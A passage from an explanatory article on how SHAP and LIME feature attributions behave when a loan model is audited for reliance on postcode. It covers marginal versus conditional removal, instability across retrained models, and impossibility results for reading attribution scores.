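| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when x₂ is kept and x₁ is removed. Marginal removal then draws x₁ from all cases, and the average output is 0.5. Conditional removal draws x₁ only from cases with x₂ = 1, all of which also have x₁ = 1.

With marginal removal, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it joins first or second, and x₂ adds nothing, so their SHAP values are 0.5 and 0. With conditional removal, whichever feature joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25, even though the model never uses x₂.

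The same thing can happen in the loan model. Suppose the applicants again belong to two equally large groups, A and B, and the auditor includes group membership G in the explanation although the model ignores it. The first applicant, who has I = H = P = 1, belongs to group A. Her SHAP values are:

| Removal method and data | I | H | P | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0 |
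| Conditional, 80% of A and 20% of B have a favourable postcode | 0.230 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.050 |
| Conditional, all of A and none of B have a favourable postcode | 0.233 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

In the last row, postcode scores below payment history. Over all applicants, postcode's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.075, compared with 0.10 for payment history, so the model would meet the credit officers' standard. Yet the formula hasn't changed, and switching only this applicant's postcode would still lower her score by 0.4.

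Even the sign of a conditional score can depend on the data alone. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves this for a feature that a malware classifier never uses. In the loan example, if 20% of A and 80% of B had a favourable postcode, the applicant's score for G would be −0.050 instead of 0.050.

### True to the model or true to the data

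Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal removal is correct in principle. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. Someone who moves to another area might also have a change in income, but an auditor who changes the postcode on an application leaves the income entry as it was. The entries directly cause the output, so the auditor can measure the effect of changing one without knowing how the real characteristics influence each other.

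In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) take the opposite view. They treat the conditional definition as the correct one and warn that KernelSHAP's independence assumption "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. They extend KernelSHAP to estimate how the absent features depend on the ones kept.

Both groups ran experiments that favoured their own method, but each group judged accuracy by its own preferred definition of the correct score. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct score for a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the marginal SHAP value for such models. Aas and colleagues measured errors against the conditional values. In their simplest simulation, a linear model with three features, ordinary KernelSHAP did worse than all of their alternatives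 once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. These results show how much the two kinds of score can differ, but not which kind an auditor should use.

Chen and colleagues tested marginal and conditional SHAP values on two practical tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set them to their averages one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression a feature's marginal score is the change in log-odds from setting it to its average. Still, the marginal score is the relevant measure for someone who wants to know which entries count against an applicant in the lender's formula.

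The second task was to find the genes that affect a cancer drug's success. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated set. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the model didn't use. However, marginal scores did about as well after the researchers switched to a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

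Another result explains why conditional scores suit questions about data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) showed in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that as a model approaches the true probabilities, its conditional scores describe how well each feature predicts the outcome. They checked this on survey data, with a model that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. To measure the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature, they trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features. The conditional scores matched these average gains.

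An auditor should therefore use marginal removal to measure how much the output depends on the postcode an applicant enters, which is what the credit officers' standard is about. Conditional removal measures how much knowing an applicant's postcode or group changes the output one would expect from the model. Its scores can show that information about a protected group reaches the model through other features, but they can't show that the model uses a particular feature.

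Conditional scores are also harder to obtain. Few or no people in the data may share an applicant's exact values for several features, so the auditor has to estimate the applicant's likely values for the remaining features. Aas and colleagues tried assuming a bell-shaped distribution for all the features together, and tried weighting training cases by their similarity to the applicant. The similarity method worked well when they conditioned on a few features, but the bell-shaped assumption did better with more. Two auditors could estimate the correlations differently and get different scores for the same model. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate about when to use each kind of score as ongoing.

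TreeSHAP doesn't solve the estimation problem. It can weight branches by the number of training cases that followed them, which partly accounts for correlations, but Aas and colleagues found that the resulting estimates of conditional values can be highly inaccurate. In Frye and colleagues' drug example, TreeSHAP's scores were closer to the marginal ones, with extra credit for features near the top of the trees.

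*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including marginal and conditional ones. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 case reviews. None of the versions improved the analysts' performance compared with seeing no explanation, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Users' confidence in a chart is therefore a poor reason for an auditor to prefer one removal method over another.

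### Combinations that no applicant could have

The main objection to marginal removal is that it can feed the model impossible inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the example of a dataset that records age and whether a person has a driving licence. Mixing one person's age with another's licence can produce a licensed driver under 16. The training data contains no such person, so the model's output for one may be arbitrary.

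LIME has the same problem, and its sampling method for tabular data can create even more mismatches. It draws each feature separately, so any two values in an altered application may conflict. The values that KernelSHAP copies from a background row are at least consistent with each other.

The effect on the scores can be large. In the two-feature example, the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1). The three models below give the same output for every real case, but they respond differently to (0, 1) and (1, 0). The table shows their scores at (1, 1), with the score for x₁ first:

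| Model | Marginal SHAP | LIME | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 6x₁ − 5x₂ | 3.0, −2.5 | 6, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Accuracy on the training data can't distinguish between these models. This is one reason retraining can change the ranking of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines this problem for audits of proxies.

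The marginal and LIME scores correctly describe three different functions. But if real applicants always have x₁ = x₂, the large scores in the last row describe behaviour that will never affect anyone. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves that models with equal outputs on all realistic inputs must have equal conditional scores. Its guarantee for marginal scores also requires equal outputs on unrealistic inputs. Developers can also build a model so that its LIME and SHAP scores look harmless.

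Unrealistic inputs can also make the explanation of an accurate model wrong. Frye and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model identified every outlier, so a correct explanation of an outlier should have given those five features the five largest scores. Marginal SHAP got a quarter of explanations wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds wrong at the highest. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

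The errors arose because mixing values from different cases created new outliers. This is an especially hard test for marginal removal, because the model's only task was to detect unusual combinations. A credit model may respond less strongly to such combinations.

The problem is more serious when the correlation is stronger. If 80% of group A have a favourable postcode, the other 20% are still real people whom the lender's model has to score. But if nobody in A has an unfavourable postcode, no real cases show how the model should treat such a person. Before relying on marginal scores, an auditor can check how many of the altered applications resemble real ones.

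### Why deleting a protected variable does not settle the matter

Suppose x₁ in the two-feature example is a protected variable, such as sex, and the lender replaces a model that outputs x₁ with one that outputs x₂. Every real applicant gets the same output as before. The marginal score for x₁ falls from 0.5 to 0, while the conditional score stays at 0.25. The zero correctly shows that the formula no longer uses x₁, but it doesn't show that the information in x₁ has stopped affecting the output.

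Perfect copies are rare, but several weaker proxies together can have a similar effect. A model may be able to infer a person's sex fairly well from occupation, marital status and working hours together, even if none of them would be enough alone. A marginal SHAP chart would spread the effect over those features and show nothing for sex.

Conditional removal can assign a nonzero score to a variable that isn't an input to the model. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal score was zero, but its conditional score was nonzero because it is correlated with the inputs. They suggest using the same method to check whether a model depends on a sensitive variable that its developer left out,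 though they note that simpler correlation checks can also find proxies.

A conditional score above zero doesn't prove that the lender is using a feature as a stand-in for group membership. A difference in incomes between the groups is enough to produce a positive score, even if the model uses only income, as with the equal treatment test.

A score of zero doesn't prove equal results either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows that a protected variable's SHAP values are an exact test of demographic parity for a linear model with independent features, but not when the features depend on each other. The earlier counterexample from Mougan and colleagues has this kind of dependence, since X is −2, −1, 1 or 2 and Z is X².

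Conditional removal doesn't help here if the model's output is X itself. People with Z = 4 have X = 2 or X = −2 equally often, so their average output is zero, the same as everyone's, and Z still has a conditional score of zero. But a lender that approves everyone with X of at least 2 approves half of the people with Z = 4 and only a quarter of all applicants. If the auditor explains the approvals instead of the model's outputs, Z gets a conditional score of 0.125 for someone with Z = 4 and X = 2. An auditor concerned with group differences should therefore examine the decisions as well as the outputs behind them.

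Comparing the groups' results directly is often an easier way to start. The auditor needs to know who belongs to each group but doesn't have to estimate conditional SHAP values.

### SHAP and LIME as evidence about the data

A lender might cite a high SHAP value for postcode as evidence that postcode affects whether borrowers repay. Business researchers often reason this way. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. They judged that 42% drew conclusions about the data from the scores, and that another 15% used ambiguous language. These conclusions were typically that a feature raised or lowered the real outcome, that one feature mattered more than another, or that certain features mattered most.

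To test such claims, the researchers simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and a known rule for approval. The true effect of each feature included its indirect effects through other features. For example, being married made an applicant more likely to have a cosigner. They trained a neural network that was right in 86% of test cases, and used SHAP and LIME to explain its predictions for 100 applicants. SHAP did no better than random numbers at recovering the signs or the ranking of the true effects. LIME did better but was still unreliable.

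In a second experiment, the researchers created 100 datasets with between 3 and 100 independent features, in which a linear rule determined the outcome without noise. The models were right in 82% to 99% of test cases. In datasets with more than 20 features, SHAP generally got the sign of a feature's effect right less than half the time, and LIME got it right only about half the time. Correlation is therefore not the only reason these scores are poor guides to real effects.

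For SHAP, much of the problem with signs follows from its definition. If a linear model has independent features, the SHAP value of feature j is

φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

where βⱼ is the feature's coefficient. A feature that raises the output gets a negative SHAP value whenever the person's value is below average. In the original loan model, a high-income applicant scores 0.175 for a favourable postcode and −0.175 for an unfavourable one, although a favourable postcode always raises the score. The negative value is a correct description of her position relative to the average. The mistake is to read it as the direction of the effect.

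Ragodos and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean. For the two loan applicants, this gives 0.175/0.5 and −0.175/−0.5, which both equal 0.35. In the researchers' loan simulation, the correction raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from about zero to about 0.6. But it made the signs for marriage and having a cosigner less accurate.

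Correlated features made SHAP and LIME less accurate overall. In the original simulation, an applicant's credit score depended on four other features, and having a cosigner depended on being married. When the researchers made these features independent and retrained the network, both methods came closer to the true effects overall. LIME could then usually identify the three most important features, which it had rarely or never done before.

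A more accurate model reduced the errors, but neither method recovered all the effects even when the network separated approvals from rejections almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). A network can predict well by combining correlated features differently from the rule that produced the data.

These experiments compare the scores with effects in the data, so they don't measure how well SHAP or LIME detects a model's reliance on a feature. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using the scores to suggest hypotheses about the data, then testing those hypotheses by other means. A lender that wants to justify its use of postcode would need evidence from repayment records, because a high SHAP value could reflect only the weight the lender's model gives to postcode.

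## Would the verdict survive retraining the model?

Lenders retrain their models when new repayment records come in. The new version may predict as well as the old one while relying on different inputs, so the verdict on postcode can change even if the auditor made no mistake either time.

### Equally accurate models can use different inputs

Suppose a lender records payment history H, postcode P and household wealth W, which is 1 if the applicant's household has more than a set amount in savings. Each feature is 1 for half the applicants and 0 for the rest. Payment history is independent of the other two, but postcode and wealth have the same value for 90% of applicants. An applicant's true chance of repaying is 0.18 + 0.2 H + 0.2 P + 0.2 W.

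The lender's training program might produce any of these models:

| Model | Formula | Average squared error | SHAP, H | SHAP, P | SHAP, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode model | 0.2 + 0.2 H + 0.36 P | 0.2072 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Wealth model | 0.2 + 0.2 H + 0.36 W | 0.2072 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Mixed model | 0.18 + 0.2 H + 0.2 P + 0.2 W | 0.2036 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The SHAP columns give mean absolute values. The postcode model has a coefficient of 0.36 because postcode also stands in for most of the effect of wealth, and the reverse is true in the wealth model. These two models predict equally well, and only slightly worse than the mixed model.

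The postcode model fails the credit officers' standard because postcode outranks payment history, while the wealth model passes. Both verdicts are correct, since changing only an applicant's postcode moves her score by 0.36 in the postcode model and not at all in the wealth model. Conditional removal would bring postcode's importance scores in the two models closer together, to about 0.12 and 0.07, but they would still fall on opposite sides of payment history's 0.10.

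Statisticians call the models that predict about equally well on the same task a Rashomon set. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* defines it as

R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

Here F is the class of models being considered, L is a measure of error, f_ref is a reference model and ε is the extra error we will accept. With the mixed model as the reference and ε = 0.005, all three loan models are in the set. The reference can be a rule already in use, such as an emergency room's flowchart for predicting how severe an injury is. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) usually takes the best model in the class instead.

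An auditor can report the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in any model in the set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents a program that can list every good sparse decision tree, which makes this range easy to find. Every accurate model passes if the highest value is below the auditor's limit, and none pass if the lowest value is above it. In the example, postcode's importance ranges from 0 to at least 0.18, so the verdict depends on which model the lender happens to have.

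A feature ranking from the best model alone can differ greatly from one based on many good models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On a dataset named "bank", the ranking from the single best tree had a τ of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 good trees. Using the best 100 trees instead of the single best tree raised τ to 0.64. These rankings are based on what happens when a feature is left out of training, not on SHAP scores, but the same problem arises for both.

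### Why no ranking can fit every version

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a paper from May 2026, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if one feature has a higher attribution than another in a model, it ranks higher.
- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every model that training could produce.
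- **Complete:** for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP values, which concerns their sum.)

The proof assumes that training can produce two models that order a pair of correlated features in opposite ways, as the postcode and wealth models do. A complete ranking must put either postcode or wealth first. If it puts postcode first, stability means the same ranking applies to the wealth model, where wealth has the higher attribution, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Putting wealth first makes the ranking unfaithful to the postcode model, where postcode has the higher attribution.

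The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. The main theorem requires only that the two models exist. Their numerical results need further assumptions about how training works, and writing these out for Lean exposed two contradictions in an early version.

The theorem is therefore certain, but it gives little information about any particular lender. In practice, it matters how often retraining reverses the order of two features and how much it changes their scores.

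### How often does the order change?

The flip rate of two features is the share of retrained models that put them in the less common order. It cannot exceed 50%. The researchers approximate it as

flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Δ is the average gap between the two features' scores across retrained models, σ is the standard deviation of that gap, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is zero on average, the rate is 50%. If it is half a standard deviation, the rate is 31%, and at two standard deviations it is 2%. In 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets, the formula worked well except for the smallest gaps, where it predicted 40% and the actual average was 18%.

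Correlation alone does not make an order unstable. The researchers trained 50 models on breast tumour measurements with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance had a flip rate of 48%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, had a rate of 2%. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important.

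Some of the instability in the tumour data came from the test rather than the models, because the researchers explained each model on a different set of cases. They first found flip rates above 10% for 162 of the 435 pairs. When they kept the training data and the explained cases the same and changed only the random seed, the number fell to 102.

It is unclear how much two features' effects must differ before their order stays the same when the model is retrained. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' true effects, one table in the paper gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives 0%. The 0% figure comes from 20 XGBoost models per setting, but the paper doesn't state the set-up for the 48% figure, so neither gives auditors a reliable threshold.

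To find out how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate over 10%. By this test, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

They call 68% a lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate is near 10%. But the count can also be too high, because a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and a large dataset may contain hundreds of correlated pairs, only one of which has to cross it. The survey also doesn't show how often a variable chosen in advance, such as postcode, would be in an unstable pair.

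Explanations of single decisions can change as well, which matters where a lender must give reasons for a refusal. The researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% had a different top reason depending on which model the researchers used.

### Boosting, Lasso and random forests

Some types of model divide credit between correlated features more unevenly than others. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this favours whichever correlated feature the model splits on first. That split removes much of the information the features share, and the first feature keeps a slight advantage that grows over later trees.

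In their idealised theory, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other feature's variance is still new to the model, where ρ is the correlation. The ratio of the two features' scores is then

1 / (1 − ρ²)

which is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. Real trees were much less lopsided. At that correlation, the first feature had between 1.3 and 2.5 times as many splits as the others, depending on the depth of the trees. Trees with three levels were the most even.

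The Lasso, which LIME can use to select features, tends to keep one of several correlated features and set the others to zero. In the theory it always does this, so the ratio is infinite. A random forest trains each tree separately on its own random sample of the data, so chance advantages average out and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The researchers derived these two results but did not test them on data.

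Other evidence also suggests that forests are relatively steady. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) compares the SHAP rankings of models trained on elite football data with different seeds. The average rank correlation was 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks.

Neural networks were also less stable than boosted trees on the tumour data, with 87% of pairs having flip rates above 10%. KernelSHAP's sampling noise caused little of this instability. When the researchers explained one fixed network 20 times with different background samples, only 11% of pairs had flip rates that high. Hwang and colleagues point out that differences in explanations between retrained models can reflect real differences in how the models behave.

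For an audit, the size of the change matters more than the flip rate. A random forest might score postcode at 0.091 and wealth at 0.089, and the next version might reverse them. Their order would be nearly random, but postcode would remain below payment history's 0.10. If a Lasso model switched from postcode to wealth, postcode's score could drop from 0.18 to 0, which would change the verdict.

### Averaging over retrained models

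The researchers' remedy is to explain many versions of the model and average the results:

1. Retrain the model about 25 times with different random seeds.
2. Compute each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every version.
3. Average these values over the versions.
4. For each pair of correlated features, divide the average gap by its standard error, s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the gap and M is the number of versions. Report a tie if the result is below 1.96.

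This gives up completeness for stability. If the lender's training produced the postcode and wealth models equally often, both features would average 0.09 and the report would show them as tied.

The full method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), also varies the training settings and picks models that use different features. This adds little stability. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.977 for both DASH and plain retraining with new seeds, compared with 0.958 for the usual practice of explaining the single best model. DASH's advantage over the single best model was far larger on the tumour data, where it raised the figure from 0.376 to 0.925.

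Caraker and colleagues also trained a single large boosted model with about as many trees as all the DASH models together. Its rankings were the least stable of all (0.938), which they attribute to the trees being trained in sequence. The large model also made bigger prediction errors than the others, so a poor fit may be part of the reason.

Twenty-five versions are not always enough. To keep the flip rate between two averages below 5%, the number of versions needed is

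M = 2.71 × (σ/Δ)²

With 25 models, the average gap must therefore be at least a third of its standard deviation. Averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1% in one simulation and to 3% to 4% in another. For the hardest pair in the tumour data, the rate was still 30%, and by the formula about 120 models are needed. The reported rate of zero with 50 models is weak evidence, because the researchers had only 50 models to average.

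Averaging can also hide a failure. Half of the models the training procedure produces would fail the credit officers' standard, with postcode's importance at 0.18. Postcode's average importance is 0.09, though no model scoring applicants would have that value. Because the average is below payment history's 0.10, the procedure would appear to meet the standard.

### Is an audit of one model a coin flip?

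*The Attribution Impossibility* applies the theorem to fairness audits. Suppose an auditor flags a model whenever a proxy such as postcode ranks above a correlated but acceptable feature such as wealth. If the two are equally important on average, the auditor will flag about half of the models that training could produce, so the researchers conclude that the verdict of a single-model audit is "a coin flip".

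An audit of one model doesn't provide enough evidence to draw conclusions about the training procedure. An auditor who happened to receive the postcode model might report that the lender's way of building models relies on postcode, while another auditor, given the wealth model, would report that it doesn't.

But the argument does not show that SHAP is wrong about the model it explains. In the researchers' lending example, the random seed affects the audit's conclusion because it determines which model the lender gets, and different models rely on different features. The researchers are therefore wrong to write that the conclusion depends on the seed and not on the model's actual reliance. Anyone who audits the postcode model with the same background data will find a score of 0.18, apart from sampling noise. The researchers concede elsewhere in the paper that the result concerns the Rashomon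 set and not a single deployed model. In their paper on boosting, they also accept that if a model uses only one of two correlated features, an attribution that reflects this is legitimate.

The result also applies only when features are nearly equal in importance and the verdict depends on their order. Suppose postcode scores 0.13 and wealth scores 0.12 in one version of a model, and the scores are reversed in the next. Both versions would fail a rule that bans any use of postcode. They would also both fail the credit officers' standard if payment history scored 0.10.

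### Auditing one model or a series of models

If the audit concerns one deployed model, the auditor should examine that exact version and not average its scores with those of other models, even if it is unusual among equally accurate models. An outside auditor should also check that the lender hasn't replaced the model during the audit, for example by submitting the same few applications at the start and end and comparing the results. The report should identify the version and state that the verdict doesn't apply to later versions.

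If the lender retrains regularly, the auditor also has to test the training procedure. That means training several versions of the model as the lender would, applying the standard to each, and reporting how many fail and by how much. If 20 versions all passed, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

The versions should differ in their training data as well as their seeds. If XGBoost uses all the rows and features for every tree, changing the seed doesn't change the model. When the researchers kept the seed fixed and trained on different 80% samples of the tumour data, 45 pairs of features were unstable. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also uses resampled data, because importance scores calculated over a Rashomon set can change when the dataset changes slightly.

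An outside auditor usually can't retrain the lender's model, so they would have to ask the lender to do it or test each new version before it goes into use. Old results soon become less useful. In a simulation of 50 successive retrainings on increasingly noisy data, the rank correlation fell from 1 to 0.18 by the 31st round and was 0.42 after the last.

If some versions fail, the lender can choose an equally accurate one that passes. In the example, it could use the wealth model instead of the postcode model, although 90% of applicants would get the same score.

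## Does a score show how the output would change if the variable changed?

An auditor who reads that postcode scored 0.175 for the first applicant might expect her output to fall by 0.175 with an unfavourable postcode. In fact it would fall by 0.4, from 1.0 to 0.6. Her SHAP values before and after the change are:

| Postcode | I | H | P | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 1.0 |
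| Unfavourable | 0.175 | 0.100 | −0.175 | 0.6 |
| Change | −0.050 | 0 | −0.350 | −0.4 |

Postcode's score drops by 0.35. Income's score drops by the other 0.05, because a high income adds less to this model's output without a favourable postcode. The first row alone doesn't show either number. A SHAP value compares the applicant with the average over the background data, while the auditor wants to compare her application before and after one edit.

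### What zero and positive scores mean

The gap is easiest to see in a model with one numerical feature, x, whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the background data. The SHAP value of x is then the model's output minus its average output.

If a model computes f(x) = x and its average output is 0.5, a person at x = 0.5 gets a SHAP value of zero for x, even though raising x to 0.6 would raise the output by 0.1.

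The function f(x) = 4x(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its average over this range is 0.67. At x = 0.6 the output is 0.96, so the SHAP value is about +0.29, yet raising x to 0.7 would lower the output to 0.84. A positive score means that the current value of x puts the output above average, but it doesn't show whether raising x would increase or decrease the output.

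*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three senses in which a model can ignore a feature: the output never depends on it, the output doesn't depend on it anywhere near the case, or the output merely has a slope of zero at the case itself. A SHAP value of zero establishes none of these, since f(x) = x has a SHAP value of zero at x = 0.5 but meets none of them. The SHAP value can also be nonzero where the slope is zero, as at the top of the curved function, where it is +0.33.

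When a model uses several features, a SHAP score can also be zero because positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose a model uses only income and postcode, and the four kinds of applicant are equally common. A favourable postcode raises the output for high-income applicants from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers it for low-income applicants from 0.8 to 0.2. For a high-income applicant with a favourable postcode, adding postcode first moves the average output from 0.55 to 0.45, while adding it after income moves the average from 0.60 to 0.70. These contributions of −0.1 and +0.1 average to zero, yet changing her postcode to an unfavourable one would lower her output by 0.2.

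The auditor could still find this reliance by checking the scores of all applicants. Low-income applicants get postcode scores of 0.2 or −0.2, so the mean absolute score across all applicants is 0.1. Raskutti and colleagues know of no evidence that cancellation is frequent in practice, at least for the causal version of Shapley values they examine.

### Models with the same score can behave in opposite ways

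Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, turned these examples into a general result. They treat reading a score as a test that uses the attributions to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near one case. For example, one hypothesis might be that raising the feature raises the output, and the other that raising it lowers the output.

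Sensitivity is the probability that the test returns "raises" when that is true, and specificity is the probability that it returns "lowers" when that is true. Both refer to the worst case among models that fit the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "raises" with probability s has a sensitivity of s and a specificity of 1 − s, which add up to 1. The theorem states that if the attribution method is complete and linear, sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1 for any test based on its scores.

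Completeness means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the base value. Linearity here applies to models that add up a separate term for each feature, such as f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂). A linear method gives each feature in such a model the score it would get if its term were the whole model.

The theorem also requires a continuous feature and a class of models rich enough that a model can change far from the case while staying the same near it. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. The loan model has only yes/no features, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but the cancellation example shows that yes/no features have a similar problem.

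The main idea of the proof fits into one feature, again spread evenly from 0 to 1:

1. Choose a person at x = 0.6 and two models that both output 0.5 there.
2. Between 0.5 and 0.7, let one model rise with a slope of 1 and the other fall with a slope of 1. Both have an average of 0.5 over this stretch.
3. Everywhere else, give both models the same constant output c. Each then has an overall average of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8c.
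4. By completeness, the feature's score must be 0.5 minus that average, which is the same for both models.

The choice of c sets the score:

| Output elsewhere (c) | Average output | SHAP value at x = 0.6, rising model | SHAP value at x = 0.6, falling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

A third model that stays flat near 0.6 would get the same scores. If a test returns "raises" with probability s for a score of +0.2, it is correct for the rising model with probability s and for the falling model with probability 1 − s. Also giving the test the person's value, the prediction and the base value wouldn't help, because these are the same for both models.

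By linearity, the same argument applies to many features. We can build a model as a sum of such terms and choose each term's average separately from that term's behaviour near the case. Any set of scores is then compatible with either hypothesis about the named variable.

Marginal SHAP values have both properties. They are complete by construction. In a model that adds up separate terms, filling in feature j changes only that feature's term, so j contributes gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the term's average, whatever order the features are filled in. The proof also covers Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the case. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* leaves open whether the result holds for conditional SHAP, which can give a feature credit for the terms of features correlated with it.

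Scores can be exact and repeatable and still not show the direction of a variable's effect. This problem is separate from the one in *The Attribution Impossibility*, which concerns rankings across retrained models.

### LIME is local, but its default settings compare bins

LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the prediction minus an average, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. LIME is also designed to address something closer to the auditor's question, since it approximates the model around one case. For the first applicant's postcode, LIME's coefficient at the default width was 0.315, nearer to the true change of 0.4 than SHAP's 0.175.

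For numerical features, the default software loses much of this advantage by sorting values into four bins. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, with a wide kernel, the coefficient is

(4/3) × (average output in the person's bin − average output overall)

This is a comparison with an average, much like a SHAP value. For f(x) = x, a person just below 0.5 gets a score of −0.17 and a person just above it gets +0.17, although the slope is 1 for both. For the curved function at x = 0.6, the average output is about 0.92 in the bin and 0.67 overall, and LIME gives +0.33. Like SHAP's, this score is positive even though raising x lowers the output there. A narrower kernel would not change these scores, because with one feature all the samples outside the bin have equal weight.

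With more features, the kernel width can change the scores a great deal. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a slightly simplified LIME on the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose slopes in x₁ and x₂ are equally steep and whose output does not depend on the eight other features. With a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients for one case were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished while the first did not. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying heavily on the size of the coefficients.

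An auditor can't fix this by making the kernel extremely narrow. *s-LIME* (2022), not to be confused with the 2021 paper of almost the same name, reports that all of LIME's coefficients on a wine dataset fell to zero at a width of 0.1. At that width, the only samples that still count are in the same bins as the input being explained. Their rows of ones and zeros are identical, so the regression has no differences from which to estimate an effect.

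Turning off the binning works better. LIME then fits a straight line to the numerical values themselves, and as the kernel narrows, the line's slope approaches the model's own slope, which is −0.8 for the curved function at x = 0.6. The slope gives the right direction for a small change in x but may give the wrong one for a large change. For example, the slope at x = 0.4 is +0.8, but raising x to 0.9 would lower the output from 0.96 to 0.36.

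### Is the theorem only about the worst case?

One objection is that the theorem can be proved with a single unusual pair of models. Lenders train models to predict repayment, and most have no reason to build one whose output rises in a narrow window and is flat everywhere else. Sensitivity and specificity over all conceivable models might therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on the models an auditor meets.

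Bilodeau and colleagues answer by proving that, in the average case, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. This is much weaker than the main theorem, since it allows a method to be right three times out of four, while guessing is right half the time. The proof also assumes that the model's average output over the baseline is zero.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also tested trained models on eight datasets. For each attribution method, it plotted ROC curves, which show sensitivity against specificity as the threshold for a positive answer changes. Random guessing gives a diagonal line. SHAP's curves often ran close to that line, so it was hard to infer from SHAP how even these ordinary trained models behaved near a case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better, but the paper gives no table of areas under the curves, so it is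 hard to say by how much.

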